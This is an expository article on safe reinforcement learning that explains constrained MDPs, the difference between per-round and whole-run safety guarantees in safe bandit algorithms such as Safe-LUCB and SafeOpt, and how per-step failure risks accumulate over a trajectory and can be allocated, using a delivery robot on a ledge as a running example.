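# From per-round safety guarantees to safety over whole trajectories in Markov decision processes

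## What are bandits, Markov decision processes and safety constraints?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, chooses actions, observes what follows and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines its goal as earning high cumulative reward while respecting safety constraints, both during training and after release. The survey lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as fields that need it.

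Most of the theory uses two mathematical models. In a bandit, the learner chooses repeatedly, and its choices don't affect the situation it faces next. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each choice helps determine the next situation.

### Bandits

The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) dates the study of the problem to Thompson's work in 1933.

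*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the bandit problem as a protocol of T rounds. In each round, the learner picks one action from a finite list and receives a reward drawn at random from that action's distribution. The running example is a doctor who picks a treatment for each patient and sees how that patient responds. The doctor never sees how the same patient would have responded to a different treatment, so the only way to learn about a treatment is to give it to someone.

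This is why a bandit learner has to explore. Suppose one treatment always yields a reward of 1/2, while another yields 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A doctor tries each once, then always prescribes whichever has the better record so far. With probability 1/4, the second treatment fails on its only trial and the doctor never returns to it. Each later patient then receives 1/4 less reward on average. Regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with always making the best available choice or, where there is a safety constraint, the best choice that satisfies it.

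In a bandit problem, the action chosen in one round does not affect the situation in later rounds. If a treatment harms one patient, the next patient's condition is no worse as a result. In a variant called the contextual bandit, the situation can differ from round to round, as when patients have different medical histories, but the doctor's last prescription still does not affect which patient comes next.

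### Markov decision processes

An MDP adds a state, which describes the learner's situation. In the episodic version that Foster and Rakhlin use, the learner starts in some state s₁. At each step h, it observes the state s_h, takes an action a_h and receives a reward. The environment then draws the next state s_{h+1} from a probability distribution that depends on s_h and a_h. The process stops after H steps, where H is called the horizon. One complete run is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is its trajectory.

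A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. For each state, and if necessary for each step number, it gives either a single action or a probability for each action. Two runs of the same policy can produce different trajectories, because the environment draws each next state at random and the policy may also choose actions at random.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The state therefore has to include anything about the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if a robot's wheel cracked ten steps ago and a cracked wheel slips more, the state has to include the fact that the wheel is cracked.

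A bandit is the special case of an MDP with a single state and H = 1, as Foster and Rakhlin point out. They also note that any episodic MDP can be treated as a bandit, with each policy as a single action and the total reward of an episode as that action's reward. However, even with only ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, which is too many to try. The learner can avoid trying them all because it sees the states and rewards during each episode and can work out which of its actions helped or hurt.

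The chain of states also makes exploration harder. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate this with a "combination lock", a row of states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other makes the reward unreachable for the rest of the episode. With 20 states, a learner that picks actions at random reaches the reward about once in a million episodes. Any bandit with two actions is far easier to explore, because a bad choice in one round doesn't rule out good choices in later rounds.

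### The delivery robot

Everything that follows uses one small example. A robot delivering a parcel reaches a fork. One route follows a ledge and takes H steps. At each step, independently of earlier steps, the robot moves forward with probability 0.999 or falls with probability p = 0.001, for example because of a gust of wind or a loose stone. The other route is a longer detour on flat ground and carries no risk. We count the detour's extra time as lost reward, not extra steps, so that both routes have the same horizon.

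In the MDP for this example, the states are the positions on the two routes, the destination, and a "fallen" state that the robot cannot leave. Each trip is an episode. A fall ends the trip, so a trip contains at most one fall. The robot's only real decision is at the fork, so a policy is just a probability of taking the ledge.

The cliff-walking gridworld in *RL q learning* is a well-known problem similar to the robot example. An agent crosses a grid whose lower edge is a cliff. Every move has a reward of −1, and a step over the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Two learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both explore by taking a random action one time in ten. Q-learning learns the short path right along the edge, so its random actions sometimes make it fall off. Sarsa takes its own random actions into account and learns a longer, safer path.

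In the gridworld, the agent's exploration causes the falls, and they would stop if it stopped exploring. In the delivery example, the wind blows the robot off the ledge in one step out of a thousand, even if the robot knows p exactly and makes no mistakes.

### Safety costs and the constrained MDP

In the gridworld, each move adds −1 to the agent's total reward and each fall adds −100. How often the agent falls is a result of this penalty, so someone who wants fewer falls has to increase the penalty and check how often the agent then falls.

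The alternative is to measure harm separately. A safety cost is a number c(s, a), usually between 0 and 1, that measures the harm of taking action a in state s. The cost may be random. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, treat it as a random variable with its own average for each state, action and step. For the delivery robot, a step on the ledge has cost 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it does not, so its average cost is p. Every step of the detour has cost 0.

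A safety limit is a cap on this cost. A constrained MDP, or CMDP, is an MDP in which the learner maximises reward subject to a limit d on the expected total cost:

E[c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_H, a_H)] ≤ d

The expectation E is an average over all the trajectories that the policy can produce. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a CMDP as an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the rest restrict what policies can do. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as the study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The "cost" in a CMDP therefore need not have anything to do with safety, and the mathematics is the same either way.

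Kushwaha and colleagues define the feasible set as the policies that satisfy all the limits, and assume that it contains at least one policy. The assumption holds for the robot, because the detour has zero cost and so meets any limit. In other problems the assumption can be a strong one, because there may be no safe way to do the task.

The best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Suppose the ledge has an expected cost above d. Taking it on every trip would break the limit, but always taking the detour would be slower than the limit requires. The best policy is to choose at random at the fork, taking the ledge with the probability that makes the expected cost exactly d. This is the correct solution to the problem as stated, though people may not accept a random choice as a safety policy.

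A common method of solving a CMDP also uses a penalty, as the gridworld does. It replaces the reward by r(s, a) − λc(s, a), where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. The method raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit. The designer of the gridworld chooses the penalty and has to accept the number of falls that results, whereas the designer of a CMDP chooses the limit and the algorithm searches for the penalty.

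### A limit on a step and a limit on a trip

A CMDP limits the cost of a whole trajectory, but many safety rules in engineering apply at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where exceeding the motors' maximum torque even once can ruin the hardware. A car has to keep a minimum distance from other vehicles at all times, and a drone has to stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common ways to write a safety constraint, including both kinds. Some cap the cost of each step, and the cap may change from step to step, as speed limits change along a road. Others cap a quantity for the whole episode, such as its total cost or the probability that it ever enters an unsafe state.

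For the delivery robot, a limit on each step might require that the probability of falling at that step be at most 0.001. The ledge meets this limit at every step, whether it is ten steps long or ten thousand, because the limit doesn't depend on H. A limit on the whole trip might require that the probability of falling at some point on the way be at most 0.01. Checking this limit requires knowing H.

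The owner of the parcel presumably cares about the second rule. Algorithms derived from the bandit literature tend to have guarantees of the first kind, because a bandit problem consists only of separate steps. The central question is therefore how safe the whole trip is if every step is "safe with high probability".

Risk accumulates over the steps, so the answer depends on H. It also depends on what "safe" means for a trip, because limiting the average over many trips differs from limiting the probability of a bad one.

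### What the robot may not know

If the robot knew p, the reward of each route and the limit, it could calculate which policy to choose. A learner usually has to discover some of this, and researchers make different assumptions about how much.

Efroni and colleagues assume that the learner does not know the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs. The robot, for example, would not know how likely a fall is, how much time the detour adds, or how much harm a fall does. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) assumes that the cost functions are known and only the transition probabilities are unknown, on the grounds that transitions are harder to learn and the method extends easily to unknown costs. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, likewise leave only the transitions unknown.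 Efroni and colleagues also mention work by Zheng and Ratliff in which the transitions are known but the rewards and costs are not.

For a robot on a ledge, it seems most natural to assume that the transitions are unknown. The designers know that a fall is bad and set the limit themselves, but they can't determine the transition probabilities p from a map.

The robot learns p from its trips, but as in a bandit, it learns only about the option it chooses. Taking the detour gives no information about the ledge, just as trying one treatment gives no information about another. To estimate p from its own experience, the robot has to walk the ledge and risk falling. The estimate also improves slowly because falls are rare. A hundred steps without a fall barely help distinguish a p of 0.001 from a p of 0.002. In part of their work, Lu and Yi avoid the danger by giving the learner a generative model,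 in effect a simulator, which supplies sample outcomes for any state and action on request. With a faithful simulator of the ledge, the robot could estimate p without risking a real fall.

Whatever the source of the data, the learner forms a confidence set, a range of values for p (or for the transition probabilities in general) that fit the data. The true value may lie outside this range if the data are, by chance, unrepresentative. The probability of that error is δ, and 1 − δ is the confidence level.

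### Symbols

Six symbols recur, and authors disagree about nearly all of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the robot | Other letters for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Failure probability of one step | 0.001 on the ledge, 0 on the detour | |
| H | Number of steps in a trajectory | Length of the ledge in steps | |
| K | Number of episodes | Number of trips | T in Foster and Rakhlin |
| d | Cost budget, the limit on a trajectory's total cost | In a CMDP, the permitted average number of falls per trip | α in Efroni and colleagues, ξ in Wachi and colleagues |
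| ξ | Permitted chance that a trajectory is unsafe | Largest acceptable probability that a trip ends in a fall | δ in Lu and Yi |
| δ | Probability that the learner's confidence sets are wrong | Chance that the data mislead the robot about p | ζ in Lu and Yi |

The last two rows are the easiest to confuse. Lu and Yi write δ for the share of trajectories that may go wrong, while Foster and Rakhlin, like most of the bandit literature, write δ for the probability that the learner's statistical guarantee fails. A reader who misses this difference will mistake a statement about randomness in the environment for one about randomness in the data. A smaller source of confusion is that Efroni and colleagues use p for the whole table of transition probabilities and d for the cost itself, not the limit on it.

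## What does a safe bandit algorithm promise in each round?

A safe bandit algorithm must choose actions that meet a safety limit in every round, but it doesn't know at the start which actions do. It can never be certain from noisy data, so its guarantees hold only with high probability. Two such guarantees are easy to confuse.

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, make a separate promise for each stage, which is their word for a round. The arm (action) X_t has an unknown mean reward, and this mean must reach a threshold b:

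P(mean reward of X_t ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ_t, for each t

The learner sets the risk level δ_t, which may differ from stage to stage. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, put all the rounds into a single statement. In their problem, a safety quantity, here called the mean harm of an action, must stay at or below a limit τ:

P(mean harm of x_t ≤ τ, for all t) ≥ 1 − δ

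The two promises differ in whether "for all t" is inside the probability. Suppose a clinical trial treats 1,000 patients, one per round, and that δ and every δ_t equal 0.05. The stagewise promise allows an average of up to 50 unsafe treatments per trial, and every trial might contain about that many. Under the all-rounds promise, at least 95 trials in 100 contain no unsafe treatments. The average could still be as high as 50, because every treatment might be unsafe in the remaining trials.

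Both promises concern means. A treatment counts as safe if its mean harm is within the limit, even though an individual patient may still react badly to it. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, note that a limit on the mean also covers yes-or-no failures. The mean harm is then the failure probability p, as with the robot's falls, so limiting it limits p.

### Safe-LUCB step by step

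Amani and colleagues prove the all-rounds promise for Safe-LUCB (safe linear upper confidence bound). An action is a vector x of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs. After playing x_t, the learner observes the loss ℓ_t = μᵀx_t plus noise, where μ is an unknown vector. The learner wants to keep the loss small, but it must also choose safe actions, which are those with μᵀBx ≤ τ. It knows the matrix B and the limit τ > 0 but never observes μᵀBx, so it has to infer from the losses which actions are safe.

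The algorithm starts with an upper bound S on ‖μ‖. Since μᵀBx ≤ ‖μ‖‖Bx‖ ≤ S‖Bx‖, every action with ‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/S is safe for any μ within that bound. These actions form the initial safe set. For example, suppose there is a single drug with B = 1, the harm per unit of dose is at most S = 2, and the limit on harm is τ = 0.5. The initial safe set then contains the doses up to 0.25.

For the first T′ rounds, the learner picks actions at random from this set, so that its data cover every direction and not just one favourite combination of drugs. After that, it repeats four steps in every round:

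1. It estimates μ by least squares. It computes the matrix A_t = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ, where the sum runs over past rounds, and the estimate μ̂_t = A_t⁻¹ Σ ℓ_s x_s. A_t records how much data the learner has in each direction, and the constant λ > 0 keeps the estimate stable while there is little.
2. It draws a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate, C_t = {v : ‖v − μ̂_t‖_A ≤ β_t}. The distance is √(uᵀA_t u) for a difference u, so the ellipsoid is narrow in directions with plenty of data.
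3. It forms the set of actions that are safe for every vector in the ellipsoid, D_t = {x : vᵀBx ≤ τ for all v in C_t}.
4. It looks for the pair of an action x in D_t and a vector v in C_t with the smallest loss vᵀx, and plays that x.

The learner is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about loss. In the one-drug example, the ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose it runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and the true harm per unit is 0.8. The learner assumes the worst case, 1.0, so it allows doses only up to 0.5, although doses up to 0.625 would be safe.

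### Why one event covers every round

Let E be the event that the ellipsoid C_t contains μ in every round t. The T′ exploration rounds are safe whether or not E occurs. In every other round, the learner's action is safe for all vectors in C_t, so if E occurs, it is safe for μ. The probability that all rounds are safe is therefore at least the probability of E, and δ bounds the probability of any unsafe action over the whole run.

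What remains is to choose β_t so that E has probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary 95% confidence interval covers the truth at one sample size fixed in advance. A learner that recomputes its interval after every round has many chances to miss. Amani and colleagues rely on a theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári from 2011, which covers all rounds together with the radius

β_t = R √(d · ln((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + λ^(1/2) S

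where R measures the size of the noise and L is the greatest length of an action. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) derives a bound of this kind by a technique called the method of mixtures. The technique builds from the noise so far a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. Such a quantity has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, however long the run. The ellipsoid can miss μ only if the quantity does reach 1/δ.

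With d = 5, R = 1, L²/λ = 1, λ^(1/2)S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 8.0 at round 1,000 and 10.2 at round 1,000,000. It grows by only about a quarter because it depends on t through the square root of a logarithm. If the actions keep covering all directions, the ellipsoid still shrinks, because A_t grows in proportion to t and the ellipsoid's width behaves like β_t/√t. The width falls by a factor of about 25 between the two rounds.

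A cruder method is to divide δ among the rounds with a union bound. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, build each ellipsoid at the level δ/(4T), where T is the number of rounds. With the same numbers and T = 1,000,000, the radius in the last round is about 13.7 instead of 10.2. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) also applies a union bound over rounds. With either method, the number of rounds enters the bound only through a logarithm.

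Khezeli and Bitar use the same ellipsoids. If their learner keeps δ_t at a constant δ, all the arms it plays are simultaneously safe with probability at least 1 − δ, which is a stronger guarantee than their stagewise definition requires.

### What safety costs in reward

The regret of Safe-LUCB depends on the slack of the best safe action x*, Δ = τ − μᵀBx*.

If Δ is positive and the learner knows its value or a positive lower bound on it, an exploration phase of order ln(T)/Δ² rounds is enough to bring x* into the estimated safe set and keep it there. From then on, the algorithm performs like an ordinary linear bandit algorithm, and its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, which no algorithm can improve on much even without a safety constraint.

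If Δ is zero, x* lies on the edge of the true safe set. The estimated set is always somewhat too small and may never include x*. Each later round adds regret proportional to the width of the ellipsoid, which is roughly 1/√T′ after T′ rounds of exploration. The total regret is about T′ + T/√T′, which is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3), and the regret is then of that order too. The same bound applies when Δ is unknown. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, before constants and logarithms.

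Amani and colleagues left open whether the T^(2/3) rate could be improved. Moradipari and colleagues describe a modification of their own algorithm that achieves order √T log T in the same setting, so the slower rate seems to come from the design of Safe-LUCB rather than from the safety requirement.

All of these algorithms need to know a safe action before they start. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" because the constraint applies from the first round. In Safe-LUCB, the safe action is zero, for instance no drug, and small doses are safe too. For the delivery robot, the safe action is the detour.

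The regret depends on how good the safe action is. Pacchiano and colleagues obtain a bound of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T, up to logarithms, where r₀ and c₀ are the safe action's mean reward and mean cost, τ is the cost limit, and the largest possible reward is 1. If r₀ = 0.5, the factor multiplying d√T is 6 when the safe action's cost is 0.1 below the limit and 51 when it is 0.01 below. The factor grows because a learner whose safe action barely meets the limit can't move far from that action without risking a violation.

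Some of the regret from staying safe is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues study learners that receive feedback through a quantum circuit, which allows regret that grows only like a power of log T. Even so, they prove that for any learner that keeps every round safe with probability at least 3/4, there is a problem where its regret is of order g · min(T, 1/Γ) with probability at least 1/2. Γ is the safe action's slack, and g is how much worse its reward is than the best safe reward. The result holds even if the learner knows Γ exactly. It also applies to ordinary learners, because a quantum learner could imitate one by measuring the result of each query.

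*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) achieves regret of order d√T without a separately supplied safe action. Its model of drug doses already contains one, because a dose of zero always has zero cost and the limit is positive. The method also limits the harm that actually occurs in a round, not just the mean harm.

Without any safe action, only a weaker guarantee is possible. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, distinguish hard enforcement, where with high probability no round violates the limit, from soft enforcement, where the total violation must only grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. They count a round's violation as the amount by which its mean exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't, so rounds below the limit don't offset rounds above it.

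They give an algorithm for each case. For hard enforcement, the learner adds random noise to its estimates of reward and harm, computes the action that would be best if the noisy estimates were true, and then moves it towards the known safe action until it is safe for every value in the confidence set. The regret is of order √(d³T), times a factor that depends on the safe action. For soft enforcement, another version achieves order √(d³T) for both regret and total violation, so the average violation per round falls like 1/√T, but no particular round is guaranteed to be safe. The main advance of both algorithms is speed. Earlier soft methods had to solve an NP-hard problem in each round, for which no fast algorithm is known, whereas the new versions solve problems with linear constraints.

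### SafeOpt and smooth functions

In a linear model, μ determines the harm of every action. But often the learner can only assume that similar actions have similar effects. For example, an engineer tuning a robot's controller may expect performance to change gradually with the settings but not know what function relates them.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues designed the SafeOpt algorithm for this case in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). An input x is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where f is an unknown function and h is the safety threshold. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that the learner needs some inputs already known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much f can change per unit of distance. The learner models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which gives an estimate and a confidence interval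 at every input.

SafeOpt uses inputs known to be safe to find others. If z is safe and the lower end of its confidence interval is l(z), then every x with l(z) − L‖z − x‖ ≥ h is also safe. With h = 0, L = 2 and l(z) = 0.6, every x within 0.3 of z is safe. After each measurement, SafeOpt updates the intervals and extends the safe set. It then measures the most uncertain of the safe inputs that might be the best or whose measurement might let the safe set grow.

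*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves safety by induction for a version with several constraints. The initial set is safe by assumption, and as long as the confidence intervals are correct, each later set contains only inputs that the Lipschitz rule certifies from the previous one. Here too, the proof covers the whole run with a single event, that the confidence intervals are correct in every round.

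Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt converges to the best input it can reach safely, which may not be the best safe input overall. If unsafe inputs separate a better region from the starting point, and the rule can't show that any input beyond them is safe, SafeOpt never enters that region. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt also uses measurements to expand the safe set in directions already known to be poor. The original work has no regret bound. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) addressed this for a related algorithm in *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*.

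The guarantee depends on the assumptions about f. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) mentions safety violations that researchers reported in 2019 after using the wrong settings for the Gaussian process. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that most such algorithms fix a constant for the width of the confidence intervals instead of computing the width that the proof requires. Users can't rely on the theorem for an algorithm that sets the width this way.

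The ambiguity over "for all t" persists in this literature, and a reader could easily describe two different guarantees as "safe with high probability". *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models* gives a lower bound on the probability that all iterations are safe. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), whose algorithm also follows SafeOpt, guarantees that at any given iteration t, the next input is safe with probability at least 1 − ν.

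### Conservative bandits and running totals

A conservative bandit has a baseline, such as the treatment a hospital uses now. The learner may experiment as long as its total reward never falls below a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned. Wu and colleagues introduced the constraint in 2016 for bandits with finitely many arms, and Kazerouni and colleagues extended it to linear bandits in 2017 with an algorithm called CLUCB. If b₀ is a known lower bound on the baseline's mean reward, the condition as Khezeli and Bitar write it is

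P(total mean reward of the first t arms ≥ (1 − α) t b₀, for all t) ≥ 1 − δ

This promise covers all rounds jointly, but it constrains only the running total of reward. Suppose b₀ = 1 and α = 0.1. After 20 rounds of the baseline, the learner has earned 20 and was required to earn 18. It can then play arms that yield nothing for two rounds, because the requirement after 22 rounds is 19.8. This may be acceptable when the reward is a company's revenue, but it is not when each round treats a different patient, because good results for the first 20 patients don't help the next two. Gangrade and Saligrama make a similar objection to bandits with a total budget, where a learner can "bank" caution in one round and take more risk in another.

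*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) adds an explicit reserve R₀ to the total, so the learner may run a deficit of up to R₀ from the start. Data from before deployment improve the learner's estimates but don't count toward the total. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead lets the expected shortfall against the baseline grow logarithmically with time.

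A learner that is safe at every stage also satisfies the cumulative condition if its stage risks sum to a small enough number. Khezeli and Bitar set the threshold at b = (1 − α)b₀ and choose risks δ_t that sum to at most δ over all stages. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm played has a mean of at least (1 − α)b₀. The means of the first t arms then sum to at least (1 − α) t b₀, for every t at once.

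In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the risks are δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²), which add up to exactly δ. With δ = 0.1, the permitted risk is about 0.06 at the first stage and 0.00000006 at the thousandth. Such small risks require wider ellipsoids. With the numbers used for Safe-LUCB above, including δ = 0.05, the radius becomes about 12.0 at round 1,000 and 16.0 at round 1,000,000, instead of 8.0 and 10.2. The expected regret is still of order √T log T, which Khezeli and Bitar prove for any risks that shrink no faster than e^(−K√t) for some constant K. The risks in the simulation meet this condition because 1/t² shrinks far more slowly.

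The reverse does not hold. In the same simulation, the baseline arm has a mean reward of 2.24 and the threshold is 80% of that. CLUCB, which only has to protect the total reward, fell below the threshold early on, while Khezeli and Bitar's learner stayed above it at every stage in all 250 runs. Their learner explores by mixing a random arm into one it knows to be safe, with a weight of 0.224 on the random arm, which is small enough to keep the mixture above the threshold whichever arm it draws. CLUCB had lower regret at first because it could explore more freely, but the stagewise learner's regret grew more slowly later as its safe set expanded. Moradipari and colleagues later developed a stagewise-safe learner that falls back on the baseline at most about log T times, compared with a bound of order √T for Khezeli and Bitar's.

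## How do per-step failure probabilities add up over a trajectory?

A safe bandit algorithm can cap the failure probability p of every step simultaneously, but the wind could still blow the robot off the ledge at any step. The probability that the robot falls at some point along the trajectory depends on p, H and how failures at different steps are related.

### How the same step risk can add up differently

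Suppose a designer knows only each step's marginal failure probability, which is an average over everything that could have happened earlier in the trip. Let F_t be the event that step t fails, with P(F_t) ≤ p for every t. The union bound, or Boole's inequality, then gives

P(at least one of F₁, …, F_H) ≤ P(F₁) + … + P(F_H) ≤ Hp

The number of failures in a trip is at least 1 whenever any step fails, so the probability of at least one failure is at most the expected number of failures, which is the sum in the middle. The inequality holds whether or not the failures are independent. Wachi and colleagues use it with the expected number of unsafe steps on the right.

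The probability of failure over a trajectory reaches this bound if failures at different steps are mutually exclusive. Suppose a ledge of 1,000 steps has exactly one loose stone, equally likely to be at any step, and the robot falls when it treads on the stone. Each step has a marginal failure probability of 0.001, but the robot falls on every trip. Since no probability exceeds 1, the general bound is min(1, Hp).

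The loose stone becomes more dangerous as the trip goes on. After 500 safe steps, it must lie at one of the remaining 500, so the risk of the next step is 1/500. After 999 safe steps, a fall is certain. A stronger assumption rules this out, namely that the risk of the next step is at most p after any safe history. The robot then survives the first step with probability at least 1 − p, and having survived it, survives the second with probability at least 1 − p, and so on. Multiplying these factors gives

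P(all H steps safe) ≥ (1 − p)^H

so the trajectory fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^H. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, prove this result for controllers that limit the risk of the next step from every safe state. The steps need not be independent. The wind may depend on the robot's position or on earlier gusts, as long as the risk never exceeds p while the robot is still safe.

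Failures at different steps can also share one cause. Suppose the robot must stay out of a strip along the edge. On one trip in a thousand, its position sensor is miscalibrated and it walks inside the strip the whole way. Each step then has a marginal failure probability of 0.001, and the whole trajectory also fails with probability 0.001, however long it is.

For p = 0.001, the probability that a trajectory fails is as follows.

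| Steps H | All failures share one cause | Risk p after every safe history | Union bound, min(1, Hp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.2% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.995% | 100% |

After every safe history, the delivery robot's risk of falling on the next step is exactly p, so its true probability of falling within H steps is 1 − (1 − p)^H. This probability passes 50% at 693 steps. For the chance of a fall on the whole trip to be at most 1%, the ledge can be no longer than ten steps.

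At 1,000 steps, the union bound is well above the robot's true risk because it counts a risk of p even for steps that the robot never reaches. The marginal probability of falling at step t is p(1 − p)^(t−1), since the robot must first survive the previous t − 1 steps. These probabilities add up to exactly the true risk, 1 − (1 − p)^H, because a trip contains at most one fall. If every step that the robot spends lying at the bottom also counts as a failure, the sum for a ten-step ledge is 5.5%, although the probability of a fall is still 1.0%.

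*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), which describes a planner for vehicles such as aircraft, calculates how much the union bound overstates the risk. Suppose a plan has N constraints and the designer divides a permitted risk ξ equally among them. The true risk is ξ if the failures are mutually exclusive, and ξ/N if they always happen together. If they are independent, the true risk is less than ξ by an amount of order ξ², so for ξ = 1% it is at least 0.995%. The paper argues that most practical problems are close to the mutually exclusive case, because hitting an obstacle at one step does not usually imply hitting one at another.

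That seems right for a crash that ends the run. It is less convincing for a car that drifts out of its lane, because the car will probably still be outside the lane at the next step.

### Working backwards from a limit on the trajectory

A designer usually starts with a permitted probability ξ that the trajectory is unsafe at some step, and derives the per-step limits from it. The requirement that the trajectory stay safe with probability at least 1 − ξ is a joint chance constraint. The simplest way to meet it is to allow each of the H steps a failure probability of at most ξ/H. By the union bound, the total risk is then at most ξ, however the failures at different steps depend on each other.

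A designer who can limit the risk after every safe history may allow slightly more risk per step than the union bound's equal share, ξ/H. Mestres and colleagues solve their formula for the step risk and get 1 − (1 − ξ)^(1/H). For ξ = 0.05 and H = 1,000, this is 0.0000513, compared with an equal share of 0.00005.

With Gaussian noise, splitting the permitted risk over many steps requires only a moderately larger safety margin at each step. Suppose a robot's sideways position is normally distributed around its planned path, and the robot fails if it crosses the edge. To keep the risk of a step at or below q, the planned path must stay at least Φ⁻¹(1 − q) standard deviations from the edge, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a single step with q = 0.05, this margin is 1.64 standard deviations. If a total risk of ξ = 0.05 is split equally over 1,000 steps, the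 margin is 3.89, and over a million steps it is 5.33. Dividing the permitted risk by 1,000 therefore multiplies the margin by only about 2.4, because extreme values are very rare under a normal distribution.

The required margin is much larger if the designer knows only the mean and variance of the noise. For this case, Mestres and colleagues derive a condition from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The margin is then √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations, or 4.36 for q = 0.05 and 141 for q = 0.00005. It grows roughly like √H, while the Gaussian margin grows only like √(log H). Over a long horizon the margin depends on rare, large gusts, so a designer who assumes Gaussian noise should have good evidence about them.

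The standard deviation can also grow during the trip. If the robot never corrects its course, the effects of successive gusts accumulate, and a margin of 3.89 standard deviations widens at every step. The planner in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* uses feedback to correct part of the difference between the actual and planned positions at each step, which can keep the variance from growing without limit.

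### Unequal shares

Giving every step an equal share of the allowed failure probability wastes risk on steps that gain little from it. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, credit Blackmore and colleagues with using Boole's inequality to split a joint chance constraint into equal shares. Ono and Williams let the shares differ, which they call risk allocation. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* illustrates the idea with a racing car that must finish quickly with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere.

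For example, suppose a path has 1,000 steps, of which ten are at a corner, and ξ = 0.05. With equal shares, the margin is 3.89 standard deviations everywhere. If each of the 990 straight steps instead has a risk of 0.00001, they use 0.0099 in total, which leaves 0.00401 for each corner step. The margin then rises to 4.26 standard deviations on the straight and falls to 2.65 at the corner.

Ono and Williams find the shares by repeating a few operations:

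1. Start with equal shares and compute the best path that respects the resulting margins.
2. Find the steps where the path stays farther from the wall than the margin requires, and reduce their shares. The current path remains permissible.
3. Give the risk saved in this way to the steps where the margin restricts the path, and compute the path again.

The path never gets worse from one round to the next. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, a convex objective and ξ ≤ 0.5, the problem of choosing the shares is convex, so any local optimum is also global. The procedure can still stop before reaching the optimum, because it has no risk left to move once the margins restrict the path at every step.

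In a simulation with a permitted failure probability of 0.03, *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) found that equal shares left the true failure probability far below the limit, while iterative allocation brought it very close. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) gives two reasons why the union bound can be too cautious. The shares may be badly chosen, and the constraints may be correlated, which no choice of shares can change.

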